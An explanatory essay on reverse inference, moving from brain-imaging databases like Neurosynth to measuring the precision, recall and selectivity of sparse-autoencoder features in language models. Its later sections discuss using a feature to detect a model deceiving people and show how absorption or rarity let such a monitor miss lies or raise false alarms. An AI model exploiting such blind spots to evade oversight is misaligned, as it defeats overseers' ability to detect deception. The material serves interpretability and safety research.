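| | 82% | 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Point in the brain | (0, 22, 26) | (0, 10, 34) |
| What makes it a pain study | The word "pain" | A reader's judgement of the topic |
| Prior probability of pain | 50%, by assumption | Pain's actual share of the literature |
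| Question it answers | How strongly does activity here favour pain, if pain was as likely as not beforehand? | Of the studies that report activity here, how many are about pain? |

Wager and colleagues describe pain as on a par with language, emotion, attention and memory. This fits the posterior probabilities, but it doesn't show that activity is equally good evidence for each. Pain accounts for about 3.5% of all studies and 12% of those with activity near this point, so activity there multiplies the odds of pain by 3.8. Memory falls from about 16% to 12%, which multiplies its odds by 0.7. This comparison is rough because it compares a reader's judgements with word counts. A better one would require someone to read a sample of studies from the whole database, including those without activity near the point. Still, the rough comparison suggests that activity there moderately favours pain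 and counts slightly against memory.

A researcher who sees unexpected activity in the dACC should therefore not conclude that the volunteer was in pain. Using priors from the database, Yarkoni found that "motor" was a much better guess than "pain" throughout the dACC, because about 18% of studies use the word "motor". But those priors reflect what researchers publish, not how likely each process is during a particular task.

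### Biases in the published record

These calculations take the database's counts at face value, and there are several reasons not to.

Neurosynth counts words in papers, which are an uncertain guide to what volunteers did or felt. Kent and colleagues point out that "pain" may appear as often in papers on social rejection as in papers on burns. Wager and colleagues note that "salience" has several meanings. BrainMap's staff can tell apart studies that use the same word differently, although the labels they assign are also proxies for what volunteers did or felt.

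The mix of published topics also affects the Bayes factor, though less directly than it affects the prior. The false-positive rate for pain is an average over all studies that are not about pain, so it depends on their topics. Suppose a region is active in 20% of pain studies, 15% of fear studies and 4% of all others. If fear accounts for 2% of the studies that are not about pain, close to its share of Neurosynth, the false-positive rate is 4.2% and the Bayes factor for pain is 4.7. If fear accounted for half of them, the Bayes factor would be 2.1, and the region would look less selective even though its responses had not changed. When a database has few studies of fear, its Bayes factor for pain therefore gives little evidence about whether activity reflects pain or fear, and researchers have to compare the two directly.

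Papers also leave out a lot. Neurosynth treats every place without a reported peak nearby as inactive, even where a small study missed a real response. *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI* predicts that many studies will remain too small, and recommends pooling them. Pooling can reveal a weak response that reaches the threshold in only some studies, but it can't recover results that researchers chose not to report. Lieberman and Eisenberger acknowledge that researchers are more likely to report activity in regions where they expect it, which would inflate the link between the dACC and pain. Yarkoni thinks this problem is real but exaggerated.

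Yarkoni worries more about differences in the strength of the experiments. Studies of pain can reliably cause intense pain with a heating device on the skin, while studies of emotion often rely on photographs, which rarely upset people much. Even if the dACC played the same role in pain and emotion, its activity would pass the threshold more often in studies of pain. Yarkoni suspects that this inflates the values for pain across much of the brain, and he knows of no good way to correct for it.

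Researchers also disagree about what to call the regions. Some call the dACC the anterior midcingulate cortex. Lieberman and Eisenberger found that studies that use the term "dACC" most often report activity just above it, in the supplementary motor area, which helps to control movement. Yarkoni admitted that he and his colleagues had made this mistake in 2011, when they gave (2, 8, 50) as a point in the dACC. He added that Lieberman and Eisenberger had done the same in an influential 2003 paper, which used activity peaking at (−6, 8, 45) to argue that social exclusion shares a neural basis with physical pain. In Neurosynth, the leading terms at that point concern movement, and "pain" has no significant association with it.

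Using coordinates avoids the confusion over names, but it doesn't account for differences in anatomy between people. In six studies that Lieberman and Eisenberger cite, about 72% of people had an extra fold next to the cingulate cortex on at least one side of the brain. The fold extends the dACC upwards. Neurosynth doesn't record who has this fold, so the same coordinates may fall in the dACC in one volunteer and in the supplementary motor area in another.

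### Newer tools

Neurosynth Compose, which Kent and colleagues introduced in January 2026, collects studies automatically and lets users choose which to include in an analysis. Its database holds 37,648 studies and 1,345,780 coordinates, and a program searches for new papers every month. Users can also choose individual comparisons within a study, such as painful versus harmless heat, which the original Neurosynth did not allow because it pooled all of a paper's coordinates. They can share their selections and notes so that others can check an analysis or repeat it when new studies appear.

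Users who do the sorting avoid the problem of words standing in for processes, but they still don't get an estimate of selectivity. Finding where 50 studies of painful heat agree is forward inference, however carefully the user chose them. To estimate selectivity, the user also needs a comparison set that represents everything else the volunteers might have been doing. Choosing that set raises the question on which Yarkoni disagreed with Lieberman and Eisenberger.

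Users of BACON, the Bayesian software that Liloia and colleagues applied to autism, don't have to rely on z-scores. *NeuroQuery, comprehensive meta-analysis of human brain mapping* describes a method that goes beyond Neurosynth's word counts. Kent and colleagues explain that NeuroQuery predicts brain activity from text, even for rare or complex concepts. They consider it better suited to generating hypotheses than to answering a specific question.

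A language model could record which task and which control condition each table of coordinates refers to, as BrainMap's staff do, but for tens of thousands of papers. Its labels would need checking, and Kent and colleagues suggest that the notes users share on Neurosynth Compose could help develop and test machine-learning methods for extracting data. More accurate labels would make it easier to separate physical pain from social pain, or a painful task from its control. But they would not restore the results that authors left out of their tables, or correct for the difference in strength between a burning sensation and an unpleasant photograph.

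## Can reverse inference work when a region is not selective?

Most brain regions take part in many processes, and better databases won't change that. Some philosophers and neuroscientists still defend inferring processes from activity in these regions. They propose comparing only two processes, working within a single task, combining several regions, or treating reverse inference as a search for explanations.

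### Comparing two named processes

The philosopher Edouard Machery argued in 2014 that a region doesn't have to be selective to provide evidence. Selectivity compares a process with everything else a person might be doing. Machery compares it with one named rival:

P(Z | X) / P(Z | Y)

Here X and Y are the two processes and Z is activity in the region. The ratio is a Bayes factor, but only for X against Y. Statisticians call P(Z | X) the likelihood of X, and likelihoodists hold that a ratio of likelihoods contains all the evidence the data provide for one hypothesis over another. Calzavarini and Cevolani point out that this version also avoids having to choose a prior.

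In Yarkoni's example, difficult working-memory tasks and pain each activate the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex 80% of the time. Suppose the region is active only 10% of the time when people look at pictures without having to remember them. The ratio for working memory against pain is still 1, but against passive viewing it is 0.8/0.1, or 8. Activity in this region would therefore help a researcher tell whether volunteers were memorising pictures or merely looking at them.

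The trouble is that both hypotheses may be false. Suppose a heating device was also touching the volunteers' arms, and that before the scan the probabilities were 60% for pain, 5% for working memory and 35% for passive viewing, with no other possibilities. Multiplying each by the probability of activity gives:

- Pain: 0.60 × 0.8 = 0.48
- Working memory: 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04
- Passive viewing: 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.035

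Dividing these by their total, 0.555, gives posteriors of 86%, 7% and 6%. The activity has multiplied the odds of working memory over passive viewing by eight, but working memory is still improbable. *Brain Imaging, Forward Inference, and Theories of Reasoning* raises the same problem for Henson's method of comparing theories, since both theories may be incorrect. In *Why I Am Not a Likelihoodist* (2016), the philosopher Greg Gandenberger acknowledges the appeal of avoiding priors that nobody can justify objectively, but argues that we can't decide what to believe from likelihood ratios alone.

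The researcher also has to choose which rival processes to compare. Someone who wants activity to look like a sign of working memory can compare working memory with passive viewing and leave out pain. Yarkoni criticized Lieberman and Eisenberger's choice of rivals for pain on much the same grounds. Machery's ratio is safest when the experiment itself leaves only two serious candidates.

### Working within a single task

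Researchers can narrow the candidates by considering only the processes that a particular task could engage. Poldrack had noted that the prior depends on the task. In *There and Up Again*, Del Pinal and Nathan (2013) point out that the false-positive rate does too, and that many critics of reverse inference overlooked this. They also distrust the Bayes factor for Broca's area, because nobody knows how many of the 3,222 comparisons in BrainMap repeat the same or a similar task, and repetitions are not independent evidence of what a region does.

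Florian Hutzler put the task into the formula. If T is the task, the Bayes factor becomes:

P(Z | X, T) / P(Z | not X, T)

His example is the left fusiform gyrus, a fold on the underside of the brain. Suppose it responds both when people look up a word in their mental lexicon, the store of words they know, and when they see a face. If volunteers see only printed words, the region's response to faces shouldn't weaken the inference that they used the lexicon.

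Invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose the region is active in 60% of tasks that engage the lexicon. Of the tasks that don't, 30% show faces, and these activate the region 80% of the time. The other 70% activate it 5% of the time.

- Across all tasks, the false-positive rate is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.275, and the Bayes factor is 0.6/0.275, or 2.2.
- In a task without faces, the false-positive rate is 0.05, and the Bayes factor is 0.6/0.05, or 12.

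The evidence has gone from weak to strong, even though the region responds to faces as much as before. But the scan adds little here, because someone who reads a word very probably uses the lexicon anyway.

Poldrack had written a signed review of Hutzler's paper for another journal. He noted that he and Wagner had made the same point about the left prefrontal cortex in 2004. Since researchers rarely have earlier data from the same task, he thought Hutzler had shown only that the method works in a "very limited domain". He also thought the title's claim that reverse inference is not a fallacy oversold the result.

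Del Pinal and Nathan try to extend the idea to a less familiar task, the moral dilemmas that Greene's team used. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save five people from a runaway trolley is to push a large person into its path. In the switch dilemma, hitting a switch diverts the trolley onto a side track, where it kills one person. Dilemmas like the footbridge produced a stronger response than dilemmas like the switch in several regions, including the amygdala, and Greene's team took this as a sign of negative emotion. The neuroscientist Elizabeth Phelps objected that the amygdala also responds to smells, sexually arousing images, faces, moving bodies and sharp contours. Del Pinal and Nathan reply that the two dilemmas don't differ in any of these, so none of them can explain why the amygdala responded more to one.

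They find novelty harder to dismiss, because some researchers think the amygdala's main function is to process novel or emotionally striking stimuli. The philosopher John Bickle suggested to them that people rarely have to consider using another person as an instrument, which would make the footbridge dilemma the more novel one. They answer that the two dilemmas are equally unfamiliar in their details, and that an experimenter could test this by varying the novelty of each.

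The example also led them to change Hutzler's formula, which has room for only one task. Greene's evidence comes from two tasks with different results, so they treat each task and its result as a pair:

P(X | ⟨footbridge, active⟩ and ⟨switch, not active⟩)

A process that both dilemmas engage equally would make this combination of results unlikely. Taking both pairs into account therefore lowers the false-positive rate.

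*Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of Greene's theory, quotes the view that his scans are "an extremely weak test" of it if the regions involved have no specific function in emotion or cognition. Ruling out smells and faces answers part of this criticism. But Del Pinal and Nathan admit that nobody can meaningfully calculate the probability of emotion given amygdala activity, and they consider inferences from the insula especially problematic.

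The method also depends on considering the plausible alternative explanations. In 2007, Marco Iacoboni and colleagues showed videos of US presidential candidates to swing voters, and interpreted a stronger amygdala response to Mitt Romney as anxiety or something like it. Del Pinal and Nathan object that Romney may just have been less well known or better looking than the other candidates. The team could have tested this by adding videos of handsome people, some famous and some unknown.

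An estimate from one task may not hold for another. Suppose a researcher applies the Bayes factor of 12 from the word task to a study in which volunteers see captions under portraits. If the faces activate the region at least 80% of the time, whether or not the volunteers read the captions, the Bayes factor there can't exceed 1/0.8, or 1.25.

Del Pinal and Nathan face this problem because of how they answer the charge that reverse inference is circular. Critics had argued that researchers assume a task engages a process and then find that process in a similar task. Del Pinal and Nathan respond that researchers can establish the amygdala's role with simple tasks unrelated to morality, such as showing people something frightening. This avoids the circularity, but evidence from frightening pictures then has to apply to moral dilemmas. Hutzler's approach avoids that step by staying within one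 task.

### Combining several regions

Clark Glymour and Catherine Hanson proposed in 2016 that researchers should infer processes from networks of regions. Poldrack had suggested the same remedy ten years earlier. If two regions, Z₁ and Z₂, are both active, the Bayes factor for the pair is:

[ P(Z₁ | X) / P(Z₁ | not X) ] × [ P(Z₂ | X, Z₁) / P(Z₂ | not X, Z₁) ]

The left-hand ratio is the selectivity of the first region alone. The right-hand ratio measures what the second region adds once we know the first is active. The pair is more selective than the first region alone only if the right-hand ratio is above 1.

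Suppose that each region is active 40% of the time with the process and 20% of the time without it, so that each has a Bayes factor of 2. The Bayes factor for the pair depends on how the two regions vary together:

| Relation between the regions | Both active with the process | Both active without it | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 16% | 4% | 4 |
| Always active together | 40% | 20% | 2 |
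| Linked, but more tightly without the process | 24% | 16% | 1.5 |
| Linked only with the process | 24% | 4% | 6 |

If the regions are independent, their Bayes factors multiply, and five such regions would give a factor of 32. If they are always active together, the second region adds no information. Most regions fall in between, because alertness, effort or a shared blood supply can raise the signal in several of them at once, whatever the person is thinking about. This dependence reduces the gain and can even make the pair less selective than either region alone, as in the third row.

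Looking at a network instead of a single region helps reverse inference most when the network's regions are active together during the process of interest and separately at other times. Researchers have to demonstrate this pattern for each network, and some well-known networks don't show it for the processes of interest. Andy's Brain Book's *Appendix G*, part of an online tutorial on brain imaging, describes a scan in which the dACC and the anterior insula on both sides are active together. These regions respond jointly to cognitive control, pain, salience and surprise, so their joint activity does little to distinguish these processes.

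The stronger evidence is also seldom available, because in the independent case both regions are active on only 16% of the occasions when the process is taking place. And the number of combinations grows quickly as regions are added. Ten regions, each active or inactive, can form 1,024 patterns, so BrainMap's 3,222 comparisons would have supplied about three examples of each on average. Researchers can instead train classifiers on whole patterns of activity. According to *Two Kinds of Reverse Inference in Cognitive Neuroscience* (Del Pinal and Nathan, 2017), this approach needs no strong assumptions about what each location does.

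### Searching for explanations

Calzavarini and Cevolani distinguish two ways in which brain-imaging researchers use abduction, Peirce's term for reasoning from an observation to a possible explanation. In *weak* reverse inference, activity suggests a hypothesis worth testing. In *strong* reverse inference, it gives researchers a reason to tentatively accept the best available explanation. Calzavarini and Cevolani argue that the debate has dealt almost entirely with the strong form, and that good objections to it have made researchers needlessly suspicious of the weak form.

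They give three examples of weak reverse inference. Xenophontos and colleagues measured the thickness of the cortex in 301 people to find the effects of extra or missing sex chromosomes, and compared the results with Neurosynth's maps for 50 topics. Regions that thickened as the number of sex chromosomes rose matched the maps for emotion, pain and inhibition, while regions that thinned matched those for vision, movement, arithmetic and attention. The team counted any correlation of at least 0.1 as a match, though at 0.1 one map accounts for only 1% of the variation in the other. They presented the matches as a guide to what to study next. Correlations this weak may be enough for that purpose, but they would be a poor basis for a conclusion.

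Databases can also reveal links that nobody was looking for. Pauli and colleagues used Neurosynth to divide the striatum into five zones and calculated likelihood ratios for psychological terms in each. The rear of the caudate nucleus was associated with working memory and arithmetic, which researchers had mostly attributed to the cortex. Pauli and colleagues think the link had escaped notice because most studies of these functions report activity in the cortex.

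Sarah Genon and colleagues found in BrainMap that one part of the left premotor cortex was active in tasks involving long-term memory, imagined scenes and deception. No existing category covered all three, so they suggested that the region performs some more basic operation, which they later described as "sequential processing". Calzavarini and Cevolani use this example to answer the objection that a database of old labels can't produce new concepts. But Genon and colleagues came up with the concept themselves, and a label broad enough to cover memory, imagination and deception will also fit many other tasks, so it needs a test that could show it is wrong.

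Strong reverse inference requires a way to decide which explanation is best, and neuroscientists haven't agreed on one. Yarkoni ranked explanations by posterior probability, while Poldrack used Bayes factors. The two can disagree. Suppose a region is active 90% of the time during pain, and 30% of the time during movement or anything else:

| Explanation | Prior | Posterior | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
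| Movement | 50% | 45% | 0.83 |
| Pain | 5% | 14% | 3 |
| Something else | 45% | 41% | 0.85 |

Movement is the most probable explanation, although the activity is slight evidence against it. The activity supports pain the most, but pain is still improbable. Pain would therefore be the wrong conclusion in strong reverse inference, though a researcher using the weak form might reasonably test it first. Peirce thought scientists should sometimes pursue an unlikely hypothesis if it could open up new lines of research.

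The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected more generally that the best available explanation may be the best of a bad lot. If nobody has thought of the true explanation, the best available one will be false. Davey (2024), in *There are No Bad Lots*, replies that people are entitled to infer the best explanation only once they have justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations. That usually happens late in an inquiry, whereas neuroscientists who find unexpected activity in a new task are at the beginning of one, so Davey's condition would rule out many of the strong reverse inferences they make. Coraci, Douven and Cevolani (2024), in *Inference to the best neuroscientific explanation*, also conclude that calling reverse inference "inference to the best explanation" isn't enough to defend it, and that each case needs its own assessment.

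This objection doesn't apply to weak reverse inference, which only proposes that a process took place and doesn't support a claim that it did. If an author suggests in the discussion section that volunteers felt disgust but never tests the idea, it remains a guess.

### Which criticisms the defences answer

The abductive account is a response to Poldrack's point that reverse inference is deductively invalid. Poldrack had already said that invalid reasoning can be useful for discovery, so Calzavarini and Cevolani mainly add a clear distinction between proposing a hypothesis and accepting it.

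The other accounts deal with low selectivity. Machery reduces the alternatives to one, Hutzler reduces them to those the task allows, as do Del Pinal and Nathan, and Glymour and Hanson look for a combination of regions that is more selective than its parts. Only Machery's approach needs no prior, because it does not assign the process a probability. When unexpected activity appears in an unfamiliar task, the case that worried Poldrack most, researchers usually have neither a short list of alternatives nor earlier data from the same task, so they can seldom justify more than weak reverse inference.

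All of these proposals still assume that the tasks in earlier studies engaged the processes they were supposed to engage. The philosopher Adina Roskies thinks this side of the problem has been neglected. In *Inference in Neuroimaging and the Problem of Cognitive Ontology* (2025), she argues that critics have been too hard on reverse inference and too trusting of forward inference, and suggests that artificial neural networks could help with both.

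All four approaches also apply to a feature in a language model, since they don't depend on what the active unit is made of. Machery's comparison is easy to carry out. If feature 4,112 fired on 90% of passages that contain reasoning and on 60% of passages that contain "therefore" but no argument, the ratio would be only 1.5, even if the feature hardly ever fired on ordinary prose. Combining features has the same dependence problem as combining regions, because two features that both respond to "therefore" are not independent pieces of evidence. A feature's label is a good example of weak reverse inference if whoever wrote it goes on to test it.

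Hutzler's approach looks even better suited to models than to brains, because a researcher can run thousands of logic puzzles of the same type and record the feature's activity on each. But to estimate the false-positive rate for that task, the researcher needs puzzles that the model answers without reasoning, perhaps because it has memorised them. The researcher also has to identify those puzzles without relying on the feature.

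## How can the selectivity of a language model feature be measured?

To measure a feature's selectivity, researchers need its sensitivity and its false-positive rate. The usual way of labelling features doesn't provide either, though both should be easy to obtain because researchers can record every firing in a model.

### What the strongest examples leave out

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. To illustrate a feature, they print extracts from the 20 texts that activate it most strongly. Their Golden Gate Bridge feature activates most strongly on references to the bridge, and more weakly on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. They also had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations of each of four features for how well the text fitted the feature's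 label. The strong activations all got high ratings. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they picked these four features because they were easy to interpret.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the time when the Golden Gate Bridge feature fires, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. This can be true even if the feature's strongest activations are all about the bridge, provided weak activations far outnumber strong ones. Suppose a feature fires on 10,000 tokens and someone reads only the top 100. If all 100 concern the bridge, the label will look perfect even if none of the other 9,900 do.

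A list of firings also leaves out every case in which the feature should have fired but didn't. In *Measuring feature sensitivity using dataset filtering*, Turner, Jermyn and Batson (2024) looked for such cases among the same four features. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate, from 0 to 10, how relevant each concept was to each of 160,000 text snippets. Then they checked whether the feature fired anywhere in the relevant snippets. The Golden Gate Bridge came up too rarely to test. The features for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions mostly did not fire on snippets about their concepts, even highly relevant ones. For example, the brain sciences feature did not fire on a passage about why nerve fibres fail to grow through scar tissue, and the tourist attractions feature did not fire on a description of Angkor Wat.

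Other features fired in some of the missed cases. One fired close to the word "brain", often where the brain sciences feature did not. Another, which seems to respond to the history of tourist attractions, fired on every snippet that scored 9 or 10 for that concept. It detected tourist attractions better than the feature with that label, which nobody could have learned from the label's top examples.

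### Precision, recall and the threshold

*Recall*, or sensitivity, is the share of cases with the concept on which the feature fires. *Precision* is the share of firings on which the concept is present, which is the posterior, P(X | Z), for the text the researcher tested. (Templeton and colleagues call precision "specificity", a word that usually means one minus the false-positive rate.) The prior is the base rate, the share of test cases in which the concept is present, so a feature's precision changes with the base rate even if its selectivity stays the same.

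Researchers often combine precision and recall into a single score, F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum. F1 is closer to the lower of the two, so it is high only when both are high.

All of these figures depend on what counts as firing. The usual rule is any strength above zero, but a researcher can set a higher threshold. Here are invented figures for feature 4,112, the "reasoning" feature from earlier, in text with a base rate of 1%:

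| Minimum strength | Recall | False-positive rate | Bayes factor | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 80% | 2% | 40 | 29% |
| Above 2 | 60% | 0.5% | 120 | 55% |
| Above 5 | 30% | 0.1% | 300 | 75% |

Raising the threshold can only lower recall, and it usually raises precision. The researcher should choose the threshold on one set of texts and measure precision on another, because a threshold that happens to suit the first set will have higher precision there than on other texts.

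A threshold also loses information by treating weak and strong firings alike. In the table, strengths between 0 and 2 occur on 20% of the tokens with reasoning and 1.5% of those without it, which gives a Bayes factor of 13. Someone who applies the top row's factor of 40 to such a weak firing will overestimate the evidence threefold.

### Do features fire on texts like their own examples?

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, found a way to estimate sensitivity for thousands of features. They avoided using labels, because a feature with an inaccurate label will seem to miss cases that it never tracked in the first place. Their method has three steps:

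1. Run 2 million tokens of text through the model and collect 15 extracts on which the feature fires, including the 10 strongest.
2. Give the extracts to another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, and have it write 10 new passages that share whatever the extracts have in common.
3. Run the new passages through the original model. The feature's sensitivity is the share on which it fires.

The team applied this to a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Of the 10,000 features they sampled, 2,061 met their criteria for testing, and most of these had high sensitivity. They also gave each feature an interpretability score, which measures how well a label predicts where the feature fires. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they did not fire on at least half of the new passages, and 23 had a sensitivity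 of 0.2 or less.

To check whether the new passages were just poor imitations, Tian and colleagues had people compare passages with a feature's real examples without knowing where each passage came from. The raters called 79% of the passages that had failed to activate the feature "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of extracts that had activated it. Most of the failures therefore seem to be due to the features.

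Average sensitivity fell from between 0.92 and 0.94 for dictionaries of about 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 for those of about a million. These averages exclude features that fired too rarely to supply 15 extracts, and features that failed to fire on more than a tenth of their own extracts once these had been cut to about 20 tokens. The exclusions removed 51% of the features from the smaller dictionaries and 79% from the largest. The remaining features are fairly common and need little context. A feature that tracked reasoning or deception might well need more than the ten preceding tokens, in which case the test would have excluded it.

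Turner and colleagues found that features mostly missed their concepts, while Tian and colleagues found that most features fired reliably. The results probably differ because Turner and colleagues started from a broad concept that people had named, whereas Tian and colleagues started from texts on which the feature already fired and tested it on similar ones. A feature that fires only on conversations about neuroscience books could have perfect sensitivity to such conversations and still miss most text about neuroscience.

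Reverse inference depends on sensitivity to the named process, because the researcher wants to infer that process. It also needs a false-positive rate, which Tian and colleagues did not measure.

### A test with known answers

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so a researcher can't be sure whether an apparent error comes from the feature or from its description. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) avoided this problem in *SynthSAEBench* by creating artificial activations from 16,384 features that they defined themselves. Each activation is a list of 768 numbers, made by adding together the directions of the features present. On average, 34 features are present at once. Some features occur only with a broader one, just as a golden retriever is always a dog, and some tend to occur together.

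They then trained sparse autoencoders on these activations. Each autoencoder had 4,096 entries, fewer than the number of true features, and a real dictionary probably also has fewer entries than the model has features. They paired each entry with the true feature whose direction was closest and counted how often the two were active together.

The best type of autoencoder, called Matryoshka, reached an average F1 of about 0.88, where 1 is perfect. Its training forces the first entries to reconstruct the activation by themselves, which encourages them to capture general concepts. For a single feature, an F1 of 0.88 means that precision and recall are both at least about 0.79. Autoencoders that used more entries per activation had higher recall but lower precision, so the number of entries partly determines this trade-off before anyone sets a threshold.

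Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained simple classifiers on the correct answers. These did better than the autoencoders, averaging 98.0% precision and 96.8% recall, so the activations contained information that the autoencoders did not recover. The comparison slightly favours the classifiers, because they had to detect only the 4,096 most common features and had a separately tuned threshold for each.

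Even the autoencoders were very selective by the standards of brain imaging. If a feature is present in 1% of activations, precision and recall of 0.88 imply a Bayes factor of about 730, compared with 2.3 for Broca's area. But the data are artificial and satisfy the assumption behind autoencoders that every feature is a direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat the benchmark as an easy case and reason that an autoencoder that fails on it is unlikely to do better on a language model.

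### Why features miss cases or fire on the wrong ones

A model represents more concepts than there are numbers in its lists, so the directions of different concepts have to overlap. In SynthSAEBench, each direction overlaps its nearest neighbour by about 0.15, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. If the neighbouring concept is present at a strength of 5, it adds 0.75 to the reading for the first concept, even when the first concept is absent. A higher threshold can remove weak false firings like this.

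An entry's strongest firings don't identify a single concept if the entry has learned a mixture. An autoencoder with too few entries reconstructs activations more accurately if it merges concepts that often occur together. For example, one entry might cover both logical argument and a formal tone, because the two often appear in the same textbooks, and its strongest firings could come from either.

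Larger dictionaries have the opposite problem, because they can split a broad concept into several narrower features. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found separate features in Gemma 2 2B for tokens that begin with a lower-case "l" and a capital "L". The two features are a sensitive detector of words that begin with the letter only when combined. Splitting does little harm if researchers find all of the narrower features and count the concept as detected when any of them fires. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) tested 15 concepts in images and Yelp reviews. With one type of autoencoder, 13 of the concepts were easiest to detect using several features, but a single feature from another type gave the best detection overall for 12 of the 15.

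Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seemed to fire on tokens that begin with "s", with an F1 of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", although the model could give the word's first letter. Instead, a narrower feature for the word "short" fired. Removing this feature's activity reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than removing any other feature's. Removing only the part that did not point in the "starts with S" direction had no significant effect. The feature for "short" had absorbed the information that the word begins with "s".

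This happens because autoencoder training penalises each active feature. Since "short" always begins with "s", one feature can represent both the word and its first letter, and the autoencoder can then reconstruct the activation as well with one active feature as with two.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features. A broad feature was present 25% of the time, and a narrow one was present 5% of the time, always alongside the broad one. The entry for the broad feature learned to fire only when the broad feature was present without the narrow one. Its precision is therefore 100% and its recall is 20/25, or 80%. The recall figure does not show that the entry misses every case with the narrow feature and no others.

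The team found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model autoencoders they tested. There was more of it in larger dictionaries and in those that use fewer features per token. A general "deception" feature might therefore fire on most lies but never on lies about money, if a narrower feature covers those. A researcher who measures only the general feature's average recall would miss this gap, and one who treats its inactivity as a sign of honesty would mistake lies about money for honest statements.

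Combining concepts can also lower recall. In a small test on artificial data, *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) found that some entries that fired for a concept alone stopped firing when a second concept was present. Few entries fired when they should not have. The loss of recall was much milder with more features, but it is a reason to test on text that mixes concepts, as real text does.

### When the process is rare

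Suppose a feature fires on 90% of the tokens at which a model is deceiving someone, and on 0.1% of all other tokens. Its Bayes factor is 900, about 400 times that of Broca's area. Now suppose that the model is deceiving someone at only 1 token in 10,000. In a million tokens:

- The model is deceiving someone at 100 tokens, and the feature fires on 90 of them.
- It is not deceiving anyone at the other 999,900, and the feature fires on about 1,000 of them.
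- The precision is 90/1,090, or about 8%.

Eleven out of twelve firings are false alarms, so a firing alone would be a poor reason to accuse the model of deception. The feature is still useful for choosing which text to read, since one in twelve flagged tokens involves deception, compared with one in 10,000 tokens overall.

With the same sensitivity, a precision of 50% would require a false-positive rate of about 0.009%. A precision of 90% would require 0.001%, or one token in 100,000. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 100,000, a researcher would have to test the feature on about 300,000 independent tokens without deception and find that it never fired. Tokens from the same passage are not independent, so in practice the test needs more tokens.

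A small balanced test would probably miss the problem. With 100 deceptive and 100 non-deceptive tokens, the feature would fire on about 90 of the deceptive tokens and would have a 90% chance of firing on none of the others. In that case, the researcher would report a precision of 100%.

A feature's false-positive rate also depends on whether it is measured per token or per answer. With a rate of 0.1% per token, 63% of honest 1,000-token answers would contain at least one false firing if false firings were independent. Real false firings tend to cluster, which lowers that share. Still, a firing somewhere in an answer is much weaker evidence than a firing on a particular token, so papers should state which of the two rates they report.

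### What a Neurosynth for features would need

Neuronpedia, Johnny Lin's open-source platform, is the closest equivalent to Neurosynth for language models. Users can search more than 50 million features and other directions from many models. A typical page shows a feature's strongest activations, the tokens it makes more or less likely, and its density (the share of tokens on which it fires). Users can also enter text to see whether the feature fires.

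A database that measured selectivity would need a defined population of inputs. Neuronpedia partly provides this. Its page for one feature of Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, lists 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, about 3.1 million tokens, from a public text collection called SlimPajama, and gives the feature's density as 0.005%. A feature database can record every token on which a feature did not fire, whereas Neurosynth can only infer where the brain was inactive.

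A feature's density alone puts limits on its selectivity. If a feature fires on 0.005% of tokens, its false-positive rate for any rare process can't be much higher than 0.005%. Its recall for a common process must also be low. If a process is under way at 1% of tokens, the feature can detect it on at most one in 200 of them. These limits hold only for text like SlimPajama. A researcher who wants to know what the feature's firing means while a model solves logic puzzles, or works for hours as an agent, needs counts from that kind of activity.

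The database would also need labels that do not depend on the feature. According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, the platform has had a language model write explanations of many features from their strongest activations. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open-source system that writes such explanations, and introduced five ways to score them with less compute.

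Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* describes one scoring method. A language model reads a label and a passage with some tokens highlighted, and judges whether those tokens should activate the feature. It does this for 100 passages on which the feature fires, drawn evenly from weak to strong firings, and for 100 on which it does not. The score is the average of the model's accuracy on the two groups. Including weak firings corrects one fault of labels based on the strongest firings. But measuring sensitivity requires sorting passages by whether the concept is present, and this method sorts them by whether the feature fired. If a concept occurs in 1 passage in 10,000, the 100 passages without a firing will almost certainly not contain it. A feature that misses nine in ten occurrences of the concept could then score as highly as one that misses none. This may be why some of the features that Tian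 and colleagues tested had high interpretability scores but low sensitivity.

A language model can label the topics of a large collection of text, as Claude did for Turner and colleagues. Processes are harder to label, because the text may not show what the model was doing. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. To label lying, an experimenter might ask a model questions it is known to answer correctly, in half of the trials give it a reason to answer falsely, and record which answers were false. Even then, the experimenter has to assume that the false answers were not honest mistakes.

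Base rates have to be estimated from a different sample. An experimenter can make half of the trials deceptive to estimate sensitivity efficiently, but that 50% is not an estimate of how often models deceive people in ordinary use. The database would need a labeled random sample of ordinary use for each setting in which someone wants to draw inferences. If a process is as rare as in the deception example, a million tokens would contain only about 100 instances.

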